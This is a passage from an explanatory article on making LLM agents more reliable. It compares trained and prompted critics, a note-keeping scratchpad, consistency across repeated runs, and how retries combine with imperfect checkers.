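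The gains did not always carry over to other kinds of work. After training on retail tasks, the same model's pass^1 on airline tasks fell from 32.5% to 19.0%, and its pass^4 fell from 24.0% to 12.0%. Training on unchecked runs hurt airline performance even more. On two smaller sets of telecom and telehealth tasks, the model trained on checked runs did better than the untrained one on both measures.

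A critic can also check an agent's actions during use, without any change to the agent. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-32B and averaged the results over the four kinds of task:

| Critic | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained critic, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
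| Trained critic, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

Using a large general model to check every action made the agent worse. The published error rates imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about two thirds of the correct actions, compared with 15 to 18% for the trained critics. These false objections made conversations longer and led the agent to make needless revisions. Allowing more rounds of revision did not steadily help either. When allowed two to five rounds, Qwen3-32B had its best pass^4 with three.

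With the larger trained critic, pass^4 rose by 8 points while pass^1 fell slightly. A customer who asks once is no more likely to get a correct result, but the agent's successes are now concentrated in tasks it solves nearly every time. The size of the gain is uncertain because the telecom set, which makes up a quarter of the average, has only 18 tasks, so one telecom task can move the average pass^4 by 1.4 points.

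Checking an action before it happens is especially valuable when the action is irreversible. For reversible mistakes, a system could instead return to a saved checkpoint. It would still have to recognise the mistake, and a checker that raises false alarms as often as GPT-4.1 did would discard a lot of good work.

### Keeping notes

Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a tool for saving notes, which might help if long runs fail because the agent forgets something. The scaffold inserted all saved notes into the instructions at every step. Across the 396 tasks, this scratchpad lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or left it unchanged for all ten models.

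Results were more mixed in an earlier trial with 19 tasks and nine models. The score on long and very long tasks fell for five models, most for Llama 3.3 70B (by 0.13) and Qwen3 32B (by 0.09), and rose by 0.05 for Mistral Nemo. Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing notes used up steps the agents needed for the task. The repeated notes also counted towards a limit of 120,000 input tokens per run.

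The paper describes the result as strong evidence against using simple memory of this kind to make agents reliable. It is good evidence against this scratchpad, but the agents also kept their full conversation history, so the notes mostly repeated what was already in the context. Notes could matter more in a scaffold that deletes or summarises old material. The published comparison also covers only average scores, which can't show whether the notes made repeated runs more alike.

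### The cost of agreement

In the experiment in *Consistency Amplifies* (2026), agents attempted each of ten tasks five times. In 71% of Claude's failures, Claude had made the same incorrect assumption in all five runs of the task. Each such task contributes five failures, so the figure comes from at most seven tasks and could be quite different on another set. GPT-5's runs first diverged at about the same step as Claude's (3.4 on average, compared with 3.2) but varied 2.1 times as much. The step at which runs first diverge is therefore a poor guide to how different they become.

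The paper concludes that consistency amplifies outcomes, whether right or wrong, and that interpreting a task correctly matters more than executing it consistently. "Amplifies" is a loose word, since repeating a mistake doesn't make it worse. But if runs keep making the same mistake, further runs don't correct or reveal it. Voting across runs selects the mistaken answer, and a filter based on agreement accepts it.

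Correcting how the agent interprets the task is more promising. On the desktop tasks that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied, clearer instructions raised both pass^1 and pass^3 for all three agents.

Variety between runs becomes useful when something can check the results. The chance that a retry succeeds after a failure is the variance between runs of the same task divided by the failure rate, so for a given success rate, a retry is more likely to succeed when runs disagree more. For Agents X and Y, the two invented agents with the same pass^1 and pass^8, a second attempt after a failure succeeds 49% of the time for X and 20% of the time for Y. If 71% of an agent's failures repeat the same wrong assumption every time, more attempts can fix at most the other 29%, even with a perfect checker.

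Variety between runs doesn't help a checker if the runs only describe the same mistaken plan in different words, because none of them is a better choice. Asking for several interpretations of the task, then pursuing each in a separate run, would probably help more than raising the temperature.

A checker can also turn varied runs into consistent results. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and the system allows it up to five attempts, stopping when a perfect checker accepts a result. The system then succeeds on 97% of requests. Its chance of succeeding on all eight of eight separate requests for that task is 78%, compared with 0.4% if the agent had only one attempt at each.

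An imperfect checker weakens this advantage. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong results, independently each time, and the agent makes up to ten attempts at a task it can't solve, the checker will accept a wrong result about 40% of the time. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment, or a reliable way to undo the previous failure, so that mistakes don't carry over.
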